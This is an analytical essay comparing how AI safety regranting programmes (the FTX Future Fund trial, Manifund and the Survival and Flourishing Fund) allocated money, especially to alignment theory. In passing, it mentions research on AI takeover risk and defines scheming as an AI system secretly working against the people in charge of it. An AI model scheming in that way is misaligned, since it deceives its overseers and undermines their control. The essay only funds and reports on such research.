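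The number of applicants matters too. ARPA-E's directors chose from a large pool and had independent reviews of every proposal, so they knew when they were disagreeing with other experts. A Manifund regrantor often considers one proposal at a time and may not know whether anyone else has read it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records allow a rough comparison with ARPA-E. In 2024, its speculation grants exceeded what the Recommenders wanted by about 4% of the total money, while more than half of ARPA-E's projects fell below the review panel's cutoff. The two figures measure different things, but the gap makes sense, since Speculators gain influence by agreeing with later evaluators and ARPA-E's directors did not gain influence that way.

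Contact between a funder and an applicant seems to help. Wagner and Alexander found that the most successful exploratory grants often came from conversations between a researcher and an officer who knew the subject, and many regrants begin the same way. Close ties among the judges are more of a problem. Villum's reviewers don't deliberate, so their opinions are probably more independent than those of regrantors who consult each other.

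In the venture capital model, the champion rule works only if partners want the same thing, and partners in a firm share its profits. AI safety grantmakers broadly share a goal, but they disagree about how to reach it, and a regrantor who backs her own student or research agenda may sincerely believe she is serving that goal. Venture capital firms eventually learn from their returns which partners championed pet projects, but a regrantor's colleagues may never learn whether she did.

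Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were hardest on proposals near their own expertise. This is a further difficulty for alignment theory, because only someone who understands an unusual theory is likely to champion it. A decision theorist with a budget might be stricter with decision theory than an outsider would be. Her strictness could help if she notices mistakes that others miss, but it could also lead her to reject rivals of her own approach.

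The largest difference is that alignment theory has no agreed measure of success. Venture capitalists can measure financial returns, and the science studies used publications, patents and citations, which are imperfect but available within a few years. A paper on how an AI system should reason about its own successors may get few citations because few people work on the problem, and experts who have read it can disagree about whether it makes any future system safer. In seed investing, a few extreme successes provide most of the returns. Without an agreed measure of success, nobody can show that the same is true of alignment theory, so supporters of hits-based giving have to assume it.

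For theoretical work, a donor can still see which projects individuals funded after larger funders had passed them over, and which of those projects later received more money. But later funding mostly reflects other funders' opinions, and those funders may have been following the first regrantor.

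## The FTX Future Fund's regranting trial of 2022

The Future Fund came closer than any other AI safety funder to running a designed test of regranting. In 2022 it gave more than 100 people six-month regranting budgets, selecting participants partly at random. It also made grants in two other ways that year. FTX collapsed about six weeks after the budgets were due to expire, and the team resigned without publishing the review it had planned.

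### How the trial worked

After a small pilot in February, the fund opened the full programme in early April, with over $100 million set aside. Beckstead and colleagues, who ran the programme, report that regrantors' budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most towards the lower end. The fund also recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budgets but sent in suggestions through a short form. Staff gave the recommenders' opinions some weight.

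The fund assigned people to the two programmes partly at random, seemingly for largely social reasons. Beckstead (2022) wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that randomisation made the scheme fairer and lowered its "expressive stakes", so that being left out was less of a judgement on anyone. Randomisation could also have allowed a useful comparison. If chance decides who gets a budget and who can only recommend grants, the two groups should be alike on average, and a difference in what they fund should come from the budget. Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pick their grantmakers by hand, so their records can't be used to separate the effect of delegating money from the effect of choosing particular people.

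The fund never published how many people it had randomised or what each group funded. There might also have been too few regrants to learn much about alignment theory. If 2% of regrants went to theory, the 168 that regrantors had made by mid-June would include only three or four.

Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, suggested borrowing a method from economics. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so economists can compare what happens to similar defendants who faced strict and lenient judges. The analogy is imperfect because recipients reached regrantors through personal contacts, so a regrantor who made more unusual grants might have known more unusual people. Whitfill also suggested approving some grants at random, which would have been more informative if someone had assessed both the funded and rejected projects years later.

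Several of the trial's rules differed from those of later schemes. The FTX Future Fund said at the launch that unspent budgets would expire after six months. This favoured regrantors who already had projects in mind, since anyone who spent the summer looking for a theorist to fund risked losing the money. The fund also said it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

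The fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, with a bonus if it later backed projects they had seeded. It didn't publish the size of this bonus. Speculation grants similarly reward a grantmaker when later evaluators agree with her. At the Future Fund, the later evaluators were the staff whose blind spots the regrantors were supposed to cover, so the bonus gave regrantors a reason to look for projects that the staff hadn't heard of but would like.

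Staff usually decided on a regrant within 72 hours. They checked mainly for legal and publicity risks, conflicts of interest and possible harm, including interference with other grantmakers' work. Beckstead and colleagues reported that they had stopped few grants, but thought they might have blocked some worthwhile ones when unsure about the risks.

### The figures for June

Beckstead and colleagues published figures for all three routes, covering grants and investments up to about mid-June:

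| Route | Number | Total | Number for AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with about 19% for the open call and 7% for the staff. These shares cover all AI grants, not only speculative alignment research. The largest regrant, $5 million to the research group Ought for a research assistant built on language models, made up almost half of the regrantors' AI total.

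The money was concentrated in a few large grants. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 smallest totalled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, but some had spent their whole budget and received more. The trial therefore tested the judgement of perhaps 50 people, and a handful of them decided where most of the money went.

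The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. The call took over twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting. One reader asked whether that comparison included the regrantors' hours, and another pointed out that the open call also took applicants' time. Regranting moves work from staff to regrantors, so part of the saving may only reflect whose hours were counted.

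Beckstead and colleagues were most excited about regranting and didn't plan to repeat the open call in the next few months. They thought the regrants were about as good as the fund's other grants, but they were judging their own programme a few months in, before most of the projects had produced anything.

### Unknown to the staff but to their taste

The fund said that a majority of the regrants were opportunities its staff wouldn't have known about by default. But it also said the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor.

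Whether the fund's staff knew about an opportunity is a separate question from whether they would have liked it. Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across it and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Without the regrantor, he might well be practising law. Biosecurity was one of the fund's main interests, so its staff would probably have liked the idea, but nobody had shown it to them.

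The two judgements also use different units. "A majority" seems to refer to the number of grants, while the 80% refers to dollars and so depends mostly on the 11 largest grants. The staff could have disliked all of the 110 smallest regrants and still been happy with more than 90% of the money. Small grants matter here because an unusual individual researcher is more likely to receive $30,000 than $3 million, and the 80% figure is compatible with a good deal of disagreement over them. It is equally compatible with none, because a single $5 million grant the staff had doubts about would account for most of the remaining 20%.

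The first judgement is encouraging about additionality but incomplete, because it compares the regrantors only with the Future Fund's own staff and leaves out other funders who might have paid. More than 30 of the regrants were for training or career changes, mostly for people who wanted to work on AI safety or similar problems. In the comments, Linchuan Zhang, who worked at the Long-Term Future Fund, invited people with such requests to apply there, where there was a process for assessing them. Some of the regrants that were new to the Future Fund may therefore have been routine for another funder.

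The 80% figure is discouraging for anyone who hoped regranting would support ideas the staff didn't believe in, because it leaves only about $6 million for grants that depended on a regrantor's different judgement. The fund offered the figure as evidence that regrantors hadn't wasted money. Some of the $6 million presumably went to odd but promising projects and some to weak ones, and the fund didn't separate them. The staff may also have overestimated how much they would have liked the grants, because they had already approved them.

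The Future Fund's staff may also have had unconventional tastes, so the other $25 million did not necessarily go to orthodox work. Their best-known theory grant suggests that they sometimes favored unusual projects.

### What reached alignment theory

The clearest theory grant in the update by Beckstead and colleagues was $1.5 million to Cornell University for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. It came through the open call, and they mentioned it as a notable example of a project they might not otherwise have considered.

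The fund approved Levine's proposal through a process much like a committee's. Two people reviewed every application to the open call, and the fund consulted at least two more subject experts on most of the successful ones. If the argument for champion rules is right, an unusual theory proposal should do badly with that many readers. Levine's did well, perhaps because an established professor is an easier choice than an unknown theorist, or because the experts who read it happened to like theory. Few regrantors could have made the grant alone, because most had budgets well below $1.5 million.

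The open call was not especially well suited to theorists. The staff said they found prototypes much more interesting than abstract descriptions, and a new mathematical framework rarely comes with a prototype. They also complained that many applications were too vague or not "action-oriented" enough.

Regrantors did fund some theory. The fund's public list, as of late July, includes $200,000 to pay a mathematician for 18 months to three years to work with Vanessa Kosoy on her learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn. This grant belongs in the narrow count, and small regrants seldom support work for that long. The wide count could also include $28,000 for a researcher to study how cryptography might apply to AI safety.

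The two grants together make up about 1.6% of the roughly $14.5 million in regrants on the public list, while Levine's grant alone was nearly 6% of the open call's money. Among the public grants, the open call gave a larger share of its money to alignment theory than regranting did, and the staff-led examples in the update include no alignment theory. But this comparison rests on very few grants. If one regrantor with a large budget had found Levine first, regranting would have had the larger share. The public list also describes only 46 of at least 168 regrants, some of them simply as "research on AI safety".

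### Secret or public regrantors

When the scheme opened, a reader asked whether the fund would name its regrantors, and the fund said it had no plans to. After the June update, another reader asked for a list sorted by subject so that applicants could write to the right person. The replies contain most of the arguments for keeping the names secret.

Jeff Kaufman thought that applicants would overwhelm anyone on a public list of regrantors. Ryan Carey argued that a list would make the scheme easy to game, because someone with a harmful project could ask each regrantor until one agreed, a form of the unilateralist's curse. Another commenter, Gavin, worried that publicity would make regrantors suspect that every new acquaintance wanted money. A former grantmaker had told him that flattery was partly why they had left the job.

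Gavin also said that secrecy leaves more room for nepotism, weakens accountability, and encourages people to socialise in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting a regrantor. He thought the open call had balanced these problems by giving strangers another way to apply, and he wanted to know how the fund would reach them without it. As a compromise, he suggested that regrantors could publish anonymous posts about what they were looking for, with an application form attached.

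Peter Wildeford had raised a related problem in a May comment on Beckstead's post. He noted that much of the fund's grantmaking was undisclosed, and that people can't easily criticise grants they don't know about. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, agreed.

Carey's argument for keeping regrantors' names secret has a drawback for unusual research. An applicant who tries 40 names until somebody agrees may have a dangerous project, or may be a theorist with an idea that 39 people don't understand, and secrecy stops both. It also favors theorists who already know a regrantor, who are the least likely to need a new kind of funder. Later schemes have moved away from secrecy. Manifund publishes each regrantor's name and reasons, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its Speculators choose whether to be named.

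### The collapse

By 1 September the Future Fund had awarded about $160 million in total, according to Fortune (2022). It had planned to assess the regranting programme more systematically in the autumn before deciding whether to keep it, and was developing a standard method for estimating the cost-effectiveness of its grants. The whole team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The Block quoted the team as having "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund (*FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*).

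*Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that some researchers never received money they had been promised, and that others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to leave his course when the funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. The Alignment Research Center, known for its theoretical work on alignment, said it intended to return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*. It isn't clear whether that grant came through the regranting program.

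The FTX estate could try to reclaim money even from recipients who had already been paid. The blogger Elizabeth, who wrote *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, received $33,000 through the regranting programme in the summer of 2022 to find and train research analysts. She had spent about 80% of it when she heard that FTX was in trouble, and she stopped the project. American bankruptcy law gave the estate two years to try to reclaim the money. After that period ended in November 2024, she decided that she shouldn't keep the rest, because FTX had stolen it from its customers. She wrote to the estate for months without an answer and planned to give the money to a food charity.

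Elizabeth is a freelancer, so she could easily drop one project. She knows another recipient who had quit a job and moved to a different country because of an FTX grant. Recipients with long projects were most at risk, since they had spent the smallest share of their money by November. A mathematician promised up to three years of salary could lose far more than a student whose summer stipend had already run out.

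As part of the rescue, Open Philanthropy, a staff-run funder, gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions and separately supported some of the affected organisations. It invited applications for the career money, so its staff now decided which of the Future Fund's individual grantees to help.

The regrantors have published little about the trial since. The fullest retrospective by any regrantor, *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, describes Manifund's programme instead. Secrecy and the risk of legal claims against people connected with the fund are probably part of the reason so little has been published.

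The trial left a successor, Manifund. In 2022 a regrantor led a $1 million investment by the Future Fund in Manifold Markets, a company that runs play-money prediction markets. A separate $500,000 grant for prediction markets whose winnings go to charity led the company to set up a non-profit, which later became Manifund.

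## What Manifund's regrantors paid for, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Future Fund's public list, Manifund's ledger covers every regrant. By July 2026 it listed 331 grants to 201 projects from 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. In August Manifund put its whole regranting budget since 2023 at $5.2 million. Its website handled $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, but that total is a poor guide to what regrantors gave because it covers everything that passes through the site. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, $2.77 million of it came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate fund that makes some of its payments through the site.

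The latest finished cycle, which Manifund calls 2025, ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Fourteen people made 146 grants to 88 projects and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. Two of the 14 gave $100 each. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) have no grants in the ledger for that cycle. The percentages below are shares of $1.98 million, the sum of the amounts in the ledger, most of which are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

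### Ten grants out of 146

These are the only rows from the 2025 cycle that belong in either count:

| Date | Regrantor | Project | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gavin Leech | Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | $10,000 | Wide only |
| June 2025 | Thomas Larsen | Acausal research and interventions | $30,000 | Narrow |
| June 2025 | Lauren Mangla | Acausal research and interventions | $30,000 | Narrow |
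| July 2025 | Ryan Kidd | Acausal research and interventions | $10,000 | Narrow |
| October 2025 | Richard Ngo | Groundless Alignment Residency 2025 | $15,000 | Narrow |
| October 2025 | Ryan Kidd | Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026 | $2,000 | Wide only |
| November 2025 | Thomas Larsen | Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | $40,000 | Narrow |
| December 2025 | Gavin Leech | PIBBSS | $25,000 | Wide only |
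| January 2026 | Thomas Larsen | Acausal research and interventions | $10,000 | Narrow |
| March 2026 | Richard Ngo | Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | $5,000 | Narrow |

The narrow count is $140,000 across four projects, or 7% of the money, and the wide count is $177,000 across seven, or 9%.

A few of these grants could be classified differently. The ledger gives only titles for the smaller projects, which makes the Groundless residency and the virtue-ethics grant hard to place. Adding the virtue-ethics grant to the narrow count would raise it to 7.6%, and dropping the residency would lower it to 6.3%. The wide count includes the seminars on guaranteed safe AI, an approach that aims for mathematical proofs that a system is safe, because few people in the field work that way. Kidd, who runs MATS, made the grant for the seminars. One scientist who had come to AI safety from another field wrote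 on Manifund that the approach was under-represented in talk series and training programmes, and gave MATS as an example.

A more generous reader might also count $21,000 for an independent researcher's "model tinkering", $30,000 for work on aligning AI with the interests of animals, and $12,000 for a project called Systems that "give a damn". A conventional funder might find all three odd, though none is alignment theory or clearly draws on an unusual science. Including them would raise the wide count to 12%. The share stays well below a fifth however the doubtful cases are classified.

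### How much of it was long-horizon

The largest project in the narrow count, on acausal interactions, is heterodox but not long-horizon. In a simple example, two copies of the same AI system must each decide whether to cooperate, without communicating. If both follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own choice will cause, each betrays the other, even though they reason alike and would both do better by cooperating.

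Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, who ran the project, wrote in their Manifund proposal that developers might train AI systems towards causal decision theory without noticing. They thought the mistake could become permanent, because a system that reasons this way would favour successors that do too, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct it. They planned to test ways of changing how language models reason about decision problems and then persuade AI companies to adopt them.

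Larsen funded this unusual work even though he thought that "zero progress" was somewhat likely and that even real progress might do harm. But the team called the work urgent, said it had "shovel-ready ideas" and wanted companies to apply the results to frontier models. By January 2026 its main project was a dataset for testing how well language models reason about questions with no known answer, such as philosophical ones. The subject is decision theory, but much of the work is fairly ordinary experimentation on current models.

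The grant for standalone world-models fits the long-horizon definition better. Its recipient, Ruthenis, calls himself an agent-foundations researcher, meaning he studies the theory of what agents are and how they reason. He wants to build a model of the world that is not itself an agent and that people can fully understand. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he recalls that at the end of 2023 he set himself a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030, about seven years away, for solving alignment, and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. A potential donor who had talked with him wrote on Manifund that he seemed smart and rigorous, but that they themselves had limited taste in theory and were a little sceptical of it compared with experiments.

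The Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar also has long-term aims. Its organisers planned for participants to spend the seminar and the next two months learning why alignment is hard, then practise research for the rest of a year-long fellowship. Mateusz Bagiński, one of the organisers, wrote on Manifund that he didn't expect most of them to acquire the skills.

Without the acausal project, the long-horizon research in the narrow count totals $45,000 to $60,000, or 2% or 3% of the cycle's money, depending on how one classifies the Groundless residency.

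The grants were also short compared with the projects they funded. Chen estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of a researcher's salary. At that rate, Ruthenis's $40,000 would last four to eight months of a seven-year plan, and the acausal team's $80,000, which was mainly for Cooper's salary, would cover eight to 16 months of it. Ruthenis was still looking for more funders and would take contributions of $1,000. The acausal team had set a low minimum on Manifund because it was applying elsewhere too. A private funder had already paid for the seminar by the time Ngo's $5,000 arrived, and the organisers were raising money for the 11 months after the seminar.

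The median of the seven grants in the narrow count was $15,000, compared with about $6,500 for all 146 grants. The six grants above $50,000 made up a third of the money, but none went to a project in either count.

### Two regrantors with a taste for it

Larsen gave $80,000 of the $140,000 in the narrow count, through three grants. He gave the other $20,000 of his $100,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. Without Larsen's grants, the narrow count would be $60,000, or about 3% of what everyone else gave. Ngo made the other two independent choices in the narrow count. The only project in it that Mangla and Kidd funded was the acausal project, which Larsen also backed.

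Leech made $35,000 of the $37,000 in wide-only grants. When Manifund listed the people it would like as regrantors in 2026, it cited Larsen for "multiple speculative research projects" and Leech for "many small, speculative projects". Together they account for 65% of the wide count. Neel Nanda and Joel Becker gave away $801,000 between them, 40% of all the money in the cycle, but funded nothing in either count. Marius Hobbhahn, Ethan Perez, Alexandra Bates, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen also funded nothing in either count.

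Theory funding in the 2025 cycle therefore depended less on the number of regrantors than on one person, Larsen, who strongly favored such projects. If Manifund had invited another forecaster in his place, standalone world-models would probably have received nothing from the scheme, and it is unclear whether Mangla or Kidd would have funded the acausal team. In January 2026 Larsen wrote that fewer people had donated to the team than he expected, and he gave it the rest of his regranting budget.

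Larsen, the acausal project's first donor, and Mangla, who made the second-largest contribution, soon became colleagues. Manifund listed Mangla under Constellation when it announced her as a regrantor, but by December she was working at the AI Futures Project, Larsen's employer. They may have formed their views separately, but a donor hoping for 13 or 14 separate opinions would want to know about this connection.

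Larsen's other reason for funding the acausal team was, as he first wrote, that Open Philanthropy didn't fund this type of work. He then corrected himself, writing that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, didn't fund it, but that Open Philanthropy's staff might still recommend it to other donors. If he was right, the obstacle was a donor's restrictions, and the staff may have thought well of the work. A staff-run fund with a different donor could have made the same grant. Delegation helped here partly because the regrantors' money came from somewhere else.

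Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, was pleased that the site could support "more speculative and philosophical work". The approval was quick, but in January 2026 the team said that, for logistical reasons, it hadn't yet drawn on the grant. The promise of the money had still helped with budgeting and with a plan to move everyone to the Bay Area. Manifund's transactions show a withdrawal of $80,050 around June 2026, a year after the first two grants.

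### Where the other 91% went

The rest of the cycle's grants, sorted by title and description, divide as follows. The boundaries between categories are rough, but moving a few small grants would not change the overall split.

| Kind of project | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, interpretability and other technical work | $576,000 | 29% |
| Strategy, policy and forecasting | $407,000 | 21% |
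| Media and public communication | $361,000 | 18% |
| Training, careers and travel | $221,000 | 11% |
| Infrastructure and advice to donors | $185,000 | 9% |
| Alignment theory (the narrow count) | $140,000 | 7% |
| Projects outside AI safety | $57,000 | 3% |
| Unusual sciences (wide count only) | $37,000 | 2% |

The technical work was mostly the kind that laboratories and large funders also pay for. The largest of these grants was Becker's $150,000 to Lyptus Research. Three regrantors gave a total of $50,000 to Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for AI models, and four gave $10,000 each to Transluce for a project on democratic oversight of AI. Regrantors spent $25,000 on TransformerLens and SAELens, two software tools for interpretability, and Abramovitch, Kidd and Chen put about $30,000 into research on isolating dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge inside language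 models.

Media projects received twice as much money as everything in the wide count. Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film, a cautionary tale about people gradually losing control of their world to AI, and Chen added $3,000. The film's makers had produced some of the only AI art Leech admired. Regrantors also paid for a musical about AI safety, a TikTok channel meant to reach ten million people, and documentaries. A cautious committee might have refused several of these. Manifund argues that people take more chances when they decide alone. That may well be right, but in this cycle regrantors took chances on films and blogs more often than on mathematical research.

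Ngo showed the same preference, although he liked some theory. He gave $20,000 to the two theory projects. He gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new researchers, because he thought hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of outreach.

Theory's share is larger if only research on AI systems and their alignment is counted. Of the $753,000 that regrantors spent on technical work, theory and unusual sciences, theory received 19% by the narrow count and 24% by the wide count. These may be the fairer figures for judging what regrantors think of alignment theory as research. They are comparable with another funder's figures only if that funder's media, policy and career grants are also excluded.

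### Forethought and Lightcone

Two grantees received a quarter of the money in the cycle, and how one classifies them matters more than all the doubtful cases above.

Forethought, the superintelligence research group that Nanda had asked to apply, received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. Nanda gave $200,000, Perez gave $100,000, and Bates, Mangla and Kidd gave the rest. Counting these grants as speculative alignment research would raise the wide count from 9% to 27% and the narrow count from 7% to 25%.

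Forethought's research is speculative in the everyday sense. Its plans for 2026 included studying whether people could make deals with AI systems to lower the risk of a takeover, and how to govern outer space. But Forethought presents itself as a strategy organisation and says that AI raises many urgent challenges "besides alignment". Its best-known work is about the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. A few of its projects come close to alignment, such as how developers should specify an AI system's character. Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that Forethought's work had opened several new areas of research to him and his collaborators. That influence is a good reason to fund Forethought, but it doesn't make Forethought an alignment theory group.

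The largest regrant of the cycle isn't heterodox either. It went to Forethought, which reported raising $5.2 million in the previous 12 months and said that Longview and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest staff-run funder, had both evaluated it and recommended it to donors in their networks. The regrants equal about 7% of the $5.2 million. Manifund advises regrantors that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million should already be known to large funders. Bates did think Forethought was still somewhat short of money, so the regrants may have helped it hire sooner.

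Lightcone Infrastructure is almost the opposite case. Bates, Mangla, Hobbhahn and Larsen gave $135,000 of the $238,000 it raised on the site. Larsen wrote that it "can't get funded from many of the usual places", and Mangla that it had a harder time than others with "the usual suspects". Supporters hope regranting will fill this gap. Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he had meant to fund individuals who study scheming, which is when an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it.

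Lightcone is a heterodox grantee, since regrantors fund it knowing that several larger funders won't. But it is general infrastructure, which neither count includes. Including it would raise the wide count to 16%, and including Forethought as well would raise it to 34%. Someone who wanted to show that regranting pays for speculative alignment work could therefore report anything from 7% to 34% from the same ledger.

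### Against 2023 and 2024

Manifund's review of 2023 gives a partial comparison. Regrantors provided all but $95,000 of the $2.01 million that Manifund sent to grants that year.

The review highlights two grants that belong in the wide count, $143,000 for Timaeus and $10,500 from Adam Gleave for introductory material on singular learning theory. Together they make up 8% of what regrantors gave. The true share must be at least that, since the review describes only a few of the year's grants. So the wide count was probably at least as high in 2023 as in 2025.

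Those 2023 grants had specialist support. Richardson mentions in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who both work on alignment theory, had endorsed the Timaeus agenda. Hubinger and Gleave, who led the two grants, had each mentored the recipient, so each of these unusual grants again began with one informed person.

The largest grant of 2023 was for conventional research. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $400,000, about a fifth of what regrantors gave that year, for computing and other costs of language model experiments that Perez was supervising. Perez had told him that the projects were badly short of computing power.

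The broader mix does seem to have shifted away from technical work. Manifund classified $1.57 million of its 2023 money, more than three-quarters, as technical AI safety. In the 2025 cycle, technical work, theory and unusual sciences made up 38% of the money, or 49% with training and careers added. Manifund's labels overlap and include some field infrastructure, so part of the fall may come from how grants were classified. But Forethought, the film and the blogging fellowship would be hard to classify as technical in any year.

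Subtracting 2023 and the 2025 cycle from the ledger's total leaves roughly $1.2 million for 2024. The 2024 grants that Manifund mentions most, such as $190,000 for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research, belong in neither count. But these are Manifund's favourites, so a theory grant that produced no visible result wouldn't be among them.

Some regrantors spent late in both periods. In 2023 those with large budgets left much of their money until the last weeks of the year, then recommended more than Manifund had set aside, so Manifund turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved. According to the review, the regrantors could probably have found better projects or funded the same ones sooner. In the 2025 cycle, Larsen and Hobbhahn both used leftover money on projects already posted on the site. Leftover money can fund odd projects, as it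 did with the acausal team, but it goes first to whoever is asking for funding when the budget runs out.

### What a ledger of grants leaves out

Payment records leave out people who asked for money and got none. In 2023 Manifund's open call drew 150 proposals, and regrantors also turned down people who wrote to them privately. If five theorists asked for money in the 2025 cycle and regrantors funded four, the scheme was very friendly to theory but had few theorists applying. If 50 asked, a 7% share would mean that most were turned down. Classifying every proposal on the site, funded or not, by the same two counts would give an estimate of how many theorists applied, but it would miss those who never wrote a proposal because they expected a refusal.

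The comparison also lacks a staff-run funder's portfolio. Coefficient Giving's public database lists 232 grants for 2025 in its two most relevant funds, and the same two counts could be applied to them, but the database has large gaps. According to the bulletin, it leaves out the $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which was to house part of the acausal project. Omitting one grant of that size could change a percentage by more than the whole wide count.

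The Long-Term Future Fund would be a fairer comparison. A committee chose its grants, which were typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Its public database records only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, in 2025, when the fund was winding down. Its records from 2023 and 2024, when it made between 100 and 200 grants a year, would be more informative. If its narrow count for those years were near 7%, Manifund's regrantors would look like any other group of people who know the field. If it were near 2%, Larsen's and Ngo's grants would be good evidence that individuals with their own budgets fund theory that a committee passes over.

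## What speculators paid for in the 2025 Survival and Flourishing Fund round

Manifund's ledger shows what regrantors chose, but not what others would have done with the same applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 records come closer to allowing that comparison. Its Speculators gave early grants on their own judgement, twelve Recommenders then evaluated the same applicants in the main round, and the fund published both results in one table.

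### How to read the table

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 88 projects, each with four recommended amounts that add up to its total recommendation. The Main Track, which had six Recommenders, gave one amount, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, with three Recommenders each, gave one apiece. The fourth comes from the simulated Recommender, which averages everyone's value curves.

Figures in round brackets are speculation grants. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) has a total of $140,000, made up of $47,000 from the Main Track, $71,000 from the Freedom Track and $22,000 from the average. Speculators had already given it $50,000 of that, leaving $90,000 to be paid.

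Curly brackets mark a matching pledge, a new feature in 2025. The fund pays a pledge only if the recipient raises money from other donors by a deadline. For example, PIBBSS had a recommendation of $1,014,000, but $994,000 of that was a one-to-one matching pledge, so it had to raise the same amount elsewhere by the end of June 2026 to collect it all. The software also gave a boost to applicants who accepted pledges. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the boost is smaller when the fund pays more per outside dollar. Recommendations that include a large pledge are therefore somewhat higher than they would have been based on the Recommenders' opinions alone.

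Only two projects have an asterisk, which means at least one Recommender publicly disendorsed the project. Neither is alignment theory. One is Ovelle Bio, a fertility company that Speculators had given $305,000.

Of the 88 projects, 82 had speculation grants, worth $7.67 million in total. All but $0.59 million of that is included in the $34.33 million recommended in the round.

### Theory's share of each column

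Every row gives the purpose as "general support", so the classification has to rest on what each recipient is known for. The narrow count has eight recipients:

- the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which has two projects in the table
- CORAL, where Vanessa Kosoy works on her learning-theoretic agenda
- John Wentworth and David Lorell, who have separate grants but work together on which concepts different minds would arrive at independently
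- James Payor, known for a lemma in logic that bears on cooperation between agents who can reason about each other
- the Eisenstat Research Program
- Live Theory
- the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute

Together they received $895,000 in speculation grants, or 11.7% of the Speculators' money, and $1.88 million in recommendations, or 5.5% of the Recommenders'. The wide count adds PIBBSS, the Topos Institute, Timaeus and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS Research), which raises the shares to 13.6% and 11.9%. The Speculators therefore gave theory about twice the share that the Recommenders did on the narrow count, but only a slightly larger share on the wide one.

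The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the hardest to place, because its name suggests foundational work without saying what the work has to do with AI. An EA Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, assigns 86% of the round to AI and 7% to biosecurity, and lists "math research" among the remaining causes. The institute and Topos are the likeliest candidates for that label. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a problem of the opposite kind. It used to be the centre of alignment theory but had turned mainly to policy and public communication by 2025, so neither count includes it. Medronho, Augur and Missing Measures have names that give no hint of what they do. These choices change the result a good deal:

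| What the count includes | Share of speculation grants | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| Narrow, without the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Narrow, without Live Theory | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Narrow, plus MIRI | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Narrow, plus Medronho, Augur and Missing Measures | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Wide count | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Wide, without the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 10.6% | 11.7% |
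| Wide, without PIBBSS | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The Speculators lead on every version of the narrow count, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. On the wide count, reclassifying one $235,000 grant would put the Recommenders ahead.

### Large bets and entry tickets

The median speculation grant in the table is $40,000, twice the 2024 median. Of the 82 grants, 43 were for $40,000 or less. Those 43 totaled $1.10 million, and the round later recommended $10.6 million for the same projects, almost ten times as much. Many of these smaller grants were probably made to get projects into the round. SecureBio, for example, received a speculation grant of $20,000 and a recommendation of $754,000.

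Grants of $100,000 or more, 24 in all, account for 71% of the Speculators' money. Four of them make up $775,000 of the narrow count's $895,000: $235,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, $210,000 for Payor, $200,000 for Wentworth and $130,000 for Lorell. The programmes that only the wide count includes received smaller grants. ACS Research and Topos got $30,000 each, PIBBSS got $20,000 and Timaeus got $70,000.

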